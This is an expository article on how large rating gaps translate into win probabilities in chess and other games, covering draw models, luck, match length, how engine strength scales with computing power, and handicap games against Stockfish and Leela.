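Suppose a weaker player loses all n games in a sample. If the games are independent and the player has probability p of winning or drawing each one, the chance of losing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 3/n. The expected score per game can't be higher than p, so the same limit applies to it.

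| Games without a point for the weaker side | Upper limit on its expected score | Gap at which the logistic curve predicts that score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 604 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,009 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,409 |
| 4 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 2,450 |

Each extra 400 points requires ten times as many games. If the favourites had won all 53 of Sonas's games at a gap of exactly 700 points, the weaker side's expected score could still have been almost 6%. Even the 4 million losses in the last row would only rule out a chance above 1 in 1.3 million, and would also be consistent with the far smaller chance that the normal curve gives.

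More games between people wouldn't solve this, because wrong ratings distort the results more as the gap grows. If one in every 500 players with a very low rating were really a strong newcomer who would score 20% against a grandmaster, these players alone would give the low-rated group an expected score of 1 in 2,500. At a gap of 1,600 points the logistic curve predicts 1 in 10,000, so most of the group's points would come from players whose ratings were wrong. Results at that gap would mainly measure how often ratings are wrong, and would be poor evidence of how often a true amateur draws with a grandmaster.

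Gaps of 2,449 points don't occur between people. Since the compression, the lowest possible FIDE rating has been 1400, about 1,450 points below Carlsen's 2853. Milvang's comparisons stop at gaps of 600 to 650 points, and Sonas's reach about 900, with very few games near that limit. At 900 points, the logistic curve gives the weaker side 1 chance in 179. The 1 in 1.3 million chance at 2,449 points is about 7,400 times smaller, and that further drop comes entirely from the formula.

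A model that fits the available games can still differ from the official formula outside the range of those games. If the amateur has titotal's compressed rating of 1460, the official formula gives an expected score of 1 in 167,000 against Stockfish. Milvang's formulas, which he built only to simulate tournaments, give about 1 in 243,000. Most of that score comes from draws, and the chance of winning is about 1 in 1.4 million.

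## How draws, luck and the number of rounds change the curve

Elo's formula gives an expected score but doesn't split it into wins and draws. The split matters a great deal to a player who needs to win, or who only needs to avoid losing. At large rating gaps, two reasonable ways of splitting the score give very different results.

### Splitting the score into wins and draws

In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson added a parameter for draws, ν (the Greek letter nu), to the Bradley–Terry model. For players of strength a and b,

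chance that the first player wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

chance of a draw = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

If ν is zero, no game ends in a draw and the first formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. If ν is 2, half of the games between equal players end in draws.

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, compares two sets of 72 games that both end 48–24, counting a draw as half a point. In the first, the stronger player wins 48 games and loses 24. In the second, he wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. The weaker player's expected score is one third in both, but his chance of winning a game is 33% in the first and 11% in the second.

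Elo's formula gives a gap of 120 points for both results. In Davidson's model, the ratio of the players' strengths depends only on wins and losses, so the stronger player is twice as strong as his opponent in the first case and four times as strong in the second. Edwards considers this undesirable because many draws suggest that two players are close. He would estimate the strengths from the scores and then fit the draw parameter. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, considers the same property an advantage because adding draws doesn't distort the comparison of wins with losses.

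Which approach is more useful depends on what happens after a draw. Edwards mentions that players in the early 19th century replayed drawn games. Under that rule, the weaker player in the second case would win 8 of every 40 games that counted, or 20%, and Davidson's ratio of 4 to 1 would be the right one to use.

Elo gave no formula for how often draws occur. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, looked for a draw model that would justify his way of updating ratings. They found one in which a player with expected score E wins with probability E², loses with probability (1 − E)² and draws with probability 2E(1 − E). This is Davidson's model with ν = 2. For titotal against Stockfish, an expected score of 1 in 1.3 million would then mean a draw about once in 650,000 games and a win about once in 1.8 trillion.

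An older model, by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper (1967), gives a much less extreme result. It treats a game as a draw unless one player outperforms the other by more than a threshold. The first player's chance of winning is a / (a + θb), where θ is at least 1 and a larger θ means more draws. With θ at 3, half the games between equals end in draws, as in Davidson's model with ν at 2. The table compares the weaker side's chance of winning under these two settings.

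| Rating gap | Expected score | Chance of winning, threshold model | Chance of winning, Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 0.83% |
| 800 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,200 |
| 2,449 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 1.8 trillion |

In the threshold model, the share of the weaker side's score that comes from wins levels off at about a fifth as the gap grows. In Davidson's model, the weaker side's winning chance falls with the square of its expected score, so wins soon become a negligible part of that score. The two models give the same draw rate between equals and the same expected score in every row, but at a gap of 2,449 points their winning chances differ by a factor of more than 250,000.

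Milvang's counts for games with an average rating of 2000 fit the threshold model, which his own formulas resemble, better than Davidson's. Players rated about 400 points below their opponents won 4.8% of roughly 11,000 games. When both models are adjusted to match the observed score and the draw rate between equals, the threshold model gives 4.0% and Davidson's gives 2.3%. Some of those wins presumably went to underrated players, which makes the comparison less reliable. The counts also don't test the models at gaps where the weaker side hardly ever wins.

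### Stronger players draw more often

Draws are more common at higher levels of play. In Milvang's data, the draw rate was 22% in games with an average rating of 1800 and 40% in games with an average of 2400. A 2026 post on the Lichess blog, *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, covers the past ten years of games between players rated 2500 or higher. Players rated 2600 drew about 60% of their games with each other, and players rated 2750 drew about 67%.

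Glickman let the draw rate vary with the players' average strength and fitted his model to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. The model fitted much better than versions with a constant draw rate. Ignoring the advantage of the first move, his formula gives a draw rate of 24% for two players rated 1500 and 28% for two rated about 1850. The paper gives 48.9% for the second pair, which doesn't follow from the formula. He suggests that stronger players draw more often because they make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans.

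At the top level, a player can have a respectable expected score but a small chance of winning. In the Lichess post's example, a player rated 2550 playing Black against one rated 2600 has an expected score of 38%, but wins only 11.6% of the time and draws 52.8%.

The draw rate also depends on what the players are aiming for. When the higher-rated player had Black, the draw rate stayed about the same until the rating gap passed 100 points. According to the post, this is because lower-rated players with White are happy to draw and have a decent chance of doing so.

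*Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2021) estimates the weaker player's chance of winning by counting every draw as a loss and subtracting an equivalent number of points from that player's rating. By its formula, the deduction is 69 points when the players' average rating is 1500 and 138 points when it is 2200. A player rated 2000 has an expected score of 8.1% against one rated 2400, but only a 3.0% chance of winning.

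### Games that nobody can win against correct play

The value of a game is the result each side can guarantee itself. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), it is a draw. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta completed a computer proof that draughts on the 8×8 board is also a draw. A person who found the drawing moves in either game could therefore avoid losing to any opponent.

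Chess has a value too, but nobody has calculated it. Most experts believe it is a draw, partly because draws have become more common as play has improved. If White could force a win from the starting position, better play should eventually make draws rarer. The best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments use unbalanced openings to get decisive games. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, the great majority of games are draws. This evidence is strong but indirect, because players who rely on similar engines could all be missing the same winning idea.

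If chess is a draw with perfect play, a perfect player's rating depends on how often the best existing players could draw against it. An engine that drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would have an expected score of 45%, which corresponds to a gap of only 35 rating points. If it drew half of its games and lost the rest, the gap would be 191 points. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because there is no perfect player to test engines against.

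In Go, most rule sets give White a fractional number of extra points, so there are no draws and one side must have a forced win. A perfect player on that side would win every game, and no finite rating gap corresponds to a perfect score. Go players have instead tried to measure the distance to perfect play in ranks. Labelle quotes a common guess that perfect play is three ranks above the top professionals.

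### How errors add up over a game

In a simple model, chess is a draw with perfect play, the opponent never errs, and a player has the same chance q of making a losing error on each move. The player survives n moves with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Surviving earns only a draw, so the expected score is half that probability.

| Chance of a losing error per move | Chance of surviving 40 moves | Expected score | Equivalent rating gap |
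|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 48% | 14 |
| 1% | 67% | 33% | 120 |
| 5% | 13% | 6.4% | 465 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.74% | 851 |
| 28.5% | about 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 2,449 |

Improvement earns few rating points near the top of the table. A player who cuts their error rate from 10% to 5% gains 386 points against the perfect opponent, while one who cuts it from 0.1% to zero gains 14.

The 28.5% error rate in the last row comes from working backwards from the calculated chance against Stockfish. That rate isn't absurd for an amateur in difficult positions, but nobody has measured it nearly precisely enough for this calculation. At 25% the chance of surviving would be 1 in 99,000, and at 32%, 1 in 5 million.

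The model's main weakness is that q is the same on every move of every game. Real positions vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose one game in a thousand is so simple that the amateur's error rate drops to 10%. These rare games alone would raise his overall chance of a draw from 1 in 650,000 to about 1 in 61,000. At very large skill gaps, a weaker player's few points may come mostly from unusually simple games, and an average error rate is a poor guide to how often those occur.

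The length of the game matters too. With an error rate of 5% per move, a player has a 36% chance of surviving 20 moves but only a 1.7% chance of surviving 80. A weaker player who can steer towards an early draw will do better than the table's figures. A stronger player can avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, which makes the game longer and probably raises the error rate.

In the same model, a ladder of intermediate opponents overstates a weak player's chance against a perfect one. Suppose one player has an error rate of 10%, another has an error rate of 1%, and the first losing error decides the game. The weaker player scores about 9%, which corresponds to a gap of 400 points. The stronger player is 120 points below a perfect player, so adding the two gaps puts the weaker player 520 points below perfection, with an expected score of 4.8%. His true score in the model is 0.74%,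 because most of his score against the stronger player came from games in which that player erred first, and a perfect player never errs. If Stockfish is close to perfect compared with people, a ladder could overstate an amateur's chance against it for the same reason.

### Measuring luck

In a game with dice or hidden cards, unlike chess, a much weaker player can win even if the stronger one makes no mistakes.

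In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) wanted a measure of luck that courts could use, because many countries restrict gambling on games that depend mainly on chance. They rated the players of each game with an Elo formula, choosing the update constant K that best predicted the results, and measured how widely the ratings spread. A wide spread indicates skill, because in a game of pure chance past results don't predict future ones and all the ratings end up nearly equal.

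As a benchmark, they took 4.25 million chess games, replaced a random half of the results with coin flips, and rated the players again. The table gives some of their figures for players with at least 25 matches. Its last column shows how many matches a player one standard deviation better than the opponent needs to play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Gap between 1st and 99th percentile | Expected score of the 99th-percentile player against the 1st | Matches needed |
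|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 1,299 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 869 | 99.3% | 3 |
| Chess with 50% coin flips | 45 | 235 | 79.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 136 | 68.6% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 122 | 66.9% | 105 |
| Crazy eights (two players) | 15 | 72 | 60.2% | 239 |

The poker data came from 191,704 online two-player tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, each counted as one match. Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three out of four chess results with coin flips to make the spread of chess ratings as narrow as poker's.

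It is tempting to read this as a guarantee for the weaker side. If a coin settles 75% of games, the weaker side scores half of those, or 37.5% of all games, however badly it plays the rest. With E as its expected score in ordinary chess, its overall expected score is

0.375 + 0.25 × E

which can't fall below 37.5%. (Some of the coin flips in the study count as draws, but that doesn't change the expected score.)

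This floor exists in the artificial version of chess but not in poker. In the study's figures, the 1st-percentile poker player has an expected score of 33.1% against the 99th-percentile player, which is already below 37.5%. The researchers matched only the spread of the ratings, and two games with the same spread can behave differently at large gaps. A poker player can also fall below any such floor by folding every hand, because he gradually loses all his chips to the forced bets and never wins a tournament.

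### A floor or a flatter curve

Luck can therefore change the curve in two ways. It can put a floor under the weaker side's chance, or it can flatten the curve so that a given difference in ability has less effect. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, include both in one formula:

chance of winning = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the difference between the two players' scores on a scale where a typical pair is one unit apart. The parameter α is the share of contests decided by pure luck, so even an infinitely bad player has a chance of α/2. The parameter β, called depth of competition, sets how steep the curve is. It is also the number of skill levels between a typical pair, if one level is the gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time. One level is about 174 rating points, so the gap between titotal and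 Stockfish would be 14 levels.

Jerdee and Newman fitted the formula to six sports and games, including chess, tennis and Scrabble, and to nine social hierarchies among people and animals. For the sports and games, they couldn't rule out that α is zero. Depth was low, with 0.68 levels between a typical pair of Scrabble players and 1.17 between a typical pair in a sample of online chess games. They suspect this is because people prefer opponents near their own strength, so a low depth doesn't mean chess itself has few levels.

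Many of the social hierarchies were different. Among captive mice, for example, the typical pair was 26 levels apart, yet the lower-ranked animal still had a noticeable chance of winning. Floors may be more common in conflicts outside games, where nobody has designed the rules to reward skill. But when the "contest" was which university hired another's doctoral graduates, the hierarchy was steep and upsets were rare.

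The results for games are weak evidence against a floor. When most contests are between similar opponents, a little more luck and a little less depth produce almost the same results, so the data can't distinguish the two well. The chess sample had only 7,007 games, Jerdee and Newman removed all draws, and they had no data from poker or backgammon, where luck is most obvious. Sonas's FIDE data are better evidence for chess, but they can't rule out very small floors either.

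Such a floor could matter more than the rating gap. If a coin toss decided one game in 50,000, the amateur's chance against Stockfish would be at least 13 times the calculated figure, and making the engine stronger would hardly reduce it.

### The number of rounds

Repeating a game reduces the influence of luck. Suppose the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each round, and the rounds are independent. Its chance of winning most of the rounds is the sum of the binomial probabilities for every number of wins above half.

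| Rounds | Chance that the stronger side wins the majority | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 52 |
| 101 | 84% | 293 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | about 1,250 |

Labelle shows that a best-of-three match multiplies a small rating gap by 3/2 and a best-of-five match by 15/8. For 101 rounds, the same calculation gives a factor of about 8.

Playing more games also lowers the floor on a weaker side's chance of winning. If that floor is 37.5% in a single game with no draws, it is 32% in a best-of-three match and only about 0.5% in a best-of-101.

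Professional poker players can earn a living from a small edge per tournament because they play very many tournaments. They also look for weak opponents. In the data of Duersch and colleagues, the average gap between two opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in poker but only 0.66 in chess. Repetition also matters in German law, where courts treat the card game Skat as a game of skill if a tournament has at least 36 rounds.

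In a single decisive encounter, the stronger side has no later rounds in which to recover from bad luck. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round would almost certainly win a series of 1,001 rounds, but it has a 45% chance of losing a single round. However, one encounter can contain many smaller ones, such as the hands in a poker tournament or the moves in a chess game. The role of luck therefore depends on how many separate chances decide the outcome and whether they are independent. For example, a hundred battles that all depend on the same secret weapon are closer to one round than to a hundred.

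The curve also depends on how the smaller contests combine. If the first side to get n rounds ahead wins, its odds of winning the contest are its odds of winning one round raised to the power n. For a side with a 55% chance of winning each round and a required lead of 10, the odds are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1. The rating gap is exactly 10 times the gap for one round, so Elo's logistic curve fits this kind of contest perfectly. If the winner is the side that wins the majority of a large fixed number of rounds, Labelle finds that the normal curve fits better.

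A chess game usually ends when one side's advantage becomes decisive, which is more like reaching a required lead than winning a majority of 40 moves. This supports the logistic curve, but only modestly, because the moves of a chess game aren't independent rounds.

### The same ability gap in different games

The gap between a 1st-percentile and a 99th-percentile player is 1,299 rating points in Go, 869 in chess and 122 in two-player poker. Some of the difference between games comes from the players sampled, since tournament chess players and online gamblers aren't equally varied groups, but some comes from the length of a match. If poker players always met in best-of-101 series, the standard deviation of their ratings would rise from 23 points to about 184, slightly more than in chess, without any change in their skill.

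Draw rules can have an equally large effect. In Szczecinski and Djebbi's draw model, replaying every drawn game until somebody wins exactly doubles the rating gap between any two players.

A rating gap therefore depends on the format of the contest as well as the players' abilities. If titotal played Stockfish in a best-of-three match without draws, his calculated chance of winning would be about 1 in 590 billion, down from 1 in 1.3 million for a single game.

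## How playing strength grows with computing power

Matches between two copies of the same engine, one with more time per move, show how a gap in computing power alone affects results. Human players can't be tested this way, because nobody can change a person's skill and keep everything else the same.

### What the extra computation does

Programmers measure how far an engine looks ahead in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. An engine that considers b moves at every ply visits about b^d positions when it searches d plies deep. The Chessprogramming Wiki calls b the effective branching factor and notes that search time is roughly proportional to the number of positions visited.

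Each extra ply multiplies the computation by a factor that depends on how many moves the engine can safely ignore. The builders of Belle, a chess machine of the late 1970s and early 1980s, assumed a factor of about 5.5. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Depth*, Ed Schröder, the programmer of ProDeo, puts his engine's factor at roughly 2. At those rates, searching ten plies deeper would take 25 million times as much computation for Belle, but only about a thousand times as much for ProDeo.

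Each additional ply multiplies the computation needed by b, whether it is the fifth or the fifteenth. If every ply also adds the same number of rating points, the rating rises by a fixed amount each time the computing power doubles. Since a rating is the logarithm of a strength, strength then grows as a power of computing power.

A modern engine can use more computing power to search for longer during the game, to run a larger neural network that scores the positions it reaches, or to train that network for longer beforehand. A larger network can score positions more accurately but takes longer over each one, so the engine searches fewer of them. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains its network by playing against itself. Its search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, and training then adjusts the network towards the move that the search found.

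### The value of one more ply

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, ran the first self-play experiments. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects his results and later ones. In 1982 Thompson played versions of Belle against each other that differed by one ply of search depth, at depths from 3 to 8, and each extra ply was worth an average of 246 points. A larger experiment in 1983 gave 217. Others later found between 195 and 232 points per ply with Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings of computing power, so Belle gained around 100 points per doubling.

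These gains showed no clear sign of shrinking at greater depths, which surprised researchers, but the matches were very short. Thompson played only 20 games per pairing. If one version scores 75% in 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to an advantage of 42 to 478 rating points. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

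He then ran such matches with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine of the time.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper version's wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

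The gain in playing strength from searching one ply deeper fell by half between 7 and 12 plies. Heinz was 95% confident that the difference was real. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found that they supported more confidence than Heinz had first stated.

Draws account for part of the decline. As both versions searched further, the deeper one drew games that it would previously have won, but it didn't lose more often. If the players had replayed every draw until somebody won, the gap would have fallen from 301 points at 7 plies to 191 at 12, a little over a third instead of a half.

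In Heinz's results, the gain in playing strength per unit of extra computation shrank as the search went deeper. A comment on the wiki's page about depth objects to comparing single plies, because going from 5 to 6 is a bigger proportional step than going from 11 to 12. It suggests comparing 12 with 10 instead. Heinz's last two gaps add up to 185 points, more than the 159 for the sixth ply, so returns did not diminish by that measure. But it leaves out the extra computation, which is multiplied twice over two plies and only once for the sixth.

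### What a doubling is worth to Stockfish

*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces measurements by Stockfish's developers of how small increases in speed affect playing strength. A 16% speed-up gained 32 points in games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 21 points in games six times as long. If the same rates held, doubling the speed would gain about 150 points in the faster games and 97 in the slower ones.

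A test of several doublings together gave a lower average. In the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, Jouni Uski quotes a match from the Stockfish wiki, played before the engine adopted a neural network. One copy had 60 seconds a game and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a gap of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. A poster in the thread *Stockfish 8* says a doubling adds about 90 points for that version at the speed they were testing.

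The copy with less time had an expected score of 22%, but it won only those 5 games, or one in 200. In a game without draws, a ratio of 112 wins to 1 would mean a gap of about 820 points, nearly four times the official one. Five games are too few to estimate that gap precisely, but an eightfold advantage in thinking time clearly reduced the weaker copy's wins by more than its score suggests.

At today's level of play, extra computing power adds little strength. By March 2026, running Stockfish 18 on four processor cores instead of two raised its rating by only about 10 points, and roughly nine in ten of its games were draws. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a poster called Laskos had extrapolated that the engine Komodo would gain nothing from a doubling once its rating reached 3700 to 3800, because all its games against itself would be draws. He called this a guess, but he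 was right about the general direction. It also fits Kominek's longer searches, in which recent versions of Stockfish levelled off.

### Hex and the highest random number

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex to study how playing strength grows with computing power. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and whoever first connects their own two sides wins. Hex is better suited than chess to finding a simple law, because draws in chess compress the ratings at the top and nobody knows how far current play is from perfect. Hex has no draws, and on boards up to 9×9 a program called MoHex plays perfectly. Researchers can also make the game harder by enlarging the board.

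Jones trained about 200 networks with his own version of AlphaZero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied network size and training length, and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Every snapshot played 1,024 games against every other on the same board, about 700 million games in all. For each amount of training computation, he took the best rating any network had reached.

On every board, the best ratings followed the same pattern. With very little computation, the networks played no better than random. Ratings then rose steadily, by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, until they levelled off at perfect play. Jones sums this up by saying that a player needs about twice the opponent's computation to win two thirds of the time.

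He also describes a toy model, for which he credits Paul Christiano, that gives exactly two thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3. In general, with amounts of computation A and B,

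chance that the first player wins = A / (A + B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with each player's computing power as its strength. Jones speculates that each Hex agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins. He treats the agreement between the model and the results as a coincidence until someone finds the same behaviour in other games.

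The toy model also matches Jones's measurements less closely than it appears to. Jones measured a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, or about 150 per doubling. A player 150 points ahead wins 70% of the time, while the toy model predicts 67%. That difference hardly matters for one doubling, but with a thousand times the computation, the toy model gives the weaker player 1 win in 1,001 games, while Jones's measured slope gives 1 in about 5,600.

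Jones found that training and search can substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

### A power law for AlphaZero

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, stated the law explicitly. If a player's strength is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent k, then a player with r times the opponent's computation has

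odds of r^k to 1

and the opponent's expected score is 1 / (1 + r^k). The toy model is the case where k equals 1.

AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago gained strength from computation at the same rate. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and as many as 288 in Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, one agent's odds of beating another were the ratio of their training computation raised to the power 0.55, provided that each network had the best size for its budget. An agent with twice its opponent's computation therefore wins only 59% of the time. For the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the exponents were 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago when the networks were trained until they stopped improving.

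Other games gave different values of k, although the agreement between the first two had suggested a general constant. Neumann and Gros found a k of 0.37 for training computation in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, though their largest networks had not trained properly. When they applied the same formula to Jones's Hex data, they got about 1.3. They could not explain the difference from their results, but suggested the type of game and the network design as possible reasons. They also warned that different training settings could change the exponents, so the power law is better supported than any particular value of k.

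Even the power law can fail. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros show that in Oware and draughts, larger networks play better up to a certain size and then get worse. Agents with other training settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so the decline wasn't caused by reaching perfect play. Neumann and Gros attribute it to how often late positions appear in training. Both games converge on a fairly small set of endings, which makes late positions unusually common. The largest networks became better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more for the result. The evidence for this explanation is mostly a correlation across four games.

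### From a ratio of computing power to a chance

Under the power law, a rating gap of D points corresponds to a computing ratio of

r = 10^(D / 400k)

If the odds of winning grow in proportion to computing power raised to the power k, each doubling of computing power adds about 120 × k Elo points. With k = 1, the 2,449-point gap between titotal and Stockfish corresponds to 1.3 million times the computing power, the same number as the odds in Stockfish's favor. Other values of k give very different multiples.

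| Exponent k | Where it comes from | Points per doubling | Weaker side's expected score against 1,000 times the computation | Ratio needed for a gap of 2,449 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Oware, training | 45 | 7.2% | 35 quadrillion |
| 0.55 | Connect Four and Pentago, training | 66 | 2.2% | 140 billion |
| 0.60 | Stockfish before neural networks, thinking time | 73 | 1.5% | 14 billion |
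| 1 | Random-number model | 120 | 0.1% | 1.3 million |
| 1.3 | Hex, training | 157 | 0.013% | 51,000 |

Under a power law, the weaker side's chance of winning falls fairly slowly as its opponent's advantage in computing power grows. If k is 1, the chance halves each time that advantage doubles, so making the chance a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times more computing power. If k is 0.55, it takes almost 300,000 times more.

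Jones used the logistic curve, as did Neumann and Gros, and it gives a much weaker side better odds than Elo's normal curve does. With k at 1, a thousandfold advantage in computing power is a gap of 1,200 points. At that gap, the weaker side has about 1 chance in 1,000 under the logistic curve, but only about 1 in 90,000 under the normal curve.

Such gaps are hard to test directly, even with programs that play thousands of games a second. The weakest Connect Four agents were almost 1,200 points below a perfect player, and several never won a game against it. Neumann and Gros had to use the ladder method again, with deliberately weakened versions of the perfect player as intermediate opponents. Jones tried to avoid the ladder by playing each snapshot against a single top agent for 64,000 games. He found a slope of about 600 points per tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 510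 when all the snapshots played each other. He considered the two results similar and the direct one noisier. If the difference is real, weak agents did worse against a near-perfect opponent than the ladder implied.

On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart. Jones infers that a random player would win one game in a million against a perfect one, and says that measuring this would take well over 10 million games. The standard formula gives one in 100,000 for that gap, which would still be too low to measure with 64,000 games per agent.

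### Where the law stops

Strength stops growing with computation once play is perfect. On a 9×9 Hex board, the whole range from random to perfect play is 2,000 points, so no amount of computation can produce a gap of 2,449. At 500 points per tenfold increase, an agent needs about 10,000 times the computation to cross that range. By Jones's fitted formula, the range on a 3×3 board is only about 240 points.

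In Connect Four, too, the agents' ratings rose steadily and then flattened within 10 points of a perfect player's. A side that already plays almost perfectly can still lose its advantage, because it has almost no room to improve while the weaker side catches up.

Each one-cell increase in the width of the Hex board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, while the gain in playing strength from a tenfold increase in computation stayed the same. A more complicated game therefore leaves more room to improve before play is perfect, so a large advantage in computing power can produce a larger gap in strength. This is probably the best argument from these experiments for expecting a computing advantage to matter more outside board games, but it depends on the gain from a tenfold increase staying the same, and that gain varied by a factor of more than three between games.

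The law also has a lower limit, so a rate measured between strong versions of an engine can't be extended down to an amateur's level. At 73 points per halving, bringing Stockfish down to titotal's level through thinking time alone would mean cutting that time by a factor of 14 billion. An engine that normally examined a hundred million positions per move would then examine less than one. The real cut would be smaller, because each halving removes more points when the search is already short.

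### Why computing power is not general intelligence

All of these experiments compare players of the same kind. Jones's agents shared a training method, as did Neumann and Gros's, and Heinz played a program against itself. More computation is a sensible stand-in for more skill in that setting, but not between different kinds of players. Neumann and Gros estimate that, if their law held for AlphaZero's chess and Go networks, these were up to a hundred times too small for the computation DeepMind used to train them. If so, two developers using the same amount of computation could end up with quite different players.

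Even within one game, a stronger player may not judge every position better. When Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks on positions reached by random moves, the large networks predicted the winner hardly better than the small ones, although they were far stronger players. In the later paper, larger networks judged positions better when the test took into account how often positions arise in play. The extra computation seems to have mostly improved the networks' handling of positions that good players reach, and the networks learned nothing about any other game.

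Human players show most clearly that strength depends on more than computing power during the game. An amateur and a grandmaster have brains of about the same size and the same time on the clock, so a law based only on that computing power would make them roughly equal. They can be 1,500 rating points apart because the grandmaster has spent many years studying chess. Counting that study as training computation would help explain the gap, but the total amount isn't enough to predict strength, because a thousand hours of chess would improve someone's Go less than a thousand hours of Go would.

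## How much of a head start offsets a skill gap in chess

People almost never win or draw against a modern engine from the normal starting position, but they sometimes do when the engine starts with pieces missing. Handicap games therefore give another measure of a skill gap, which is the head start the weaker side needs to score evenly.

### An amateur with extra pieces

titotal played Stockfish 14 at the highest level Lichess offers, where the engine gets one second per move. The table gives the games he describes and the range of true winning chances that fits each record at 95% confidence.

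| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's record | Winning chance, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games | 0.05% to 11% |
| Knight | No wins in a few games | |

He sums these up as winning rates of about 90%, 50% and 2%. The 50% comes from so few games that it could easily be wrong, but the difference between the queen and the rook is too large to be luck. On the logistic curve, a player who scores 90% against Stockfish has a rating of about 3930, so an extra queen was worth about 2,800 points to a player rated 1100.

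titotal won by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), he began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have few pieces left with which to set traps.

By the same count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal found the rook handicap far harder. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his advantage. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has spent years on handicap play, gives different values for the starting position. Counting a particular pawn as 1, he puts a knight at 3,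 a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Two bishops are then worth 7, close to a queen and far more than a rook, which fits titotal's results much better.

titotal also suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when giving a rook, because a person can choose traps that a particular opponent is likely to miss. Programmers have since built something like that ability into an engine.

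### Grandmasters with an extra knight

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. Since about the end of 2023, volunteers have run versions of it on Lichess that start with pieces missing. Kaufman adjusts the settings and runs most of these programs on his home computers. By December 2025, the programs had played more than a million games.

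In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the engine played blitz without a knight about as well as a person with a FIDE rating of 2700. The estimate came from about 140 games, few of them against players above 2500. In March the grandmaster David Navara beat the engine, winning six games, drawing two and losing two.

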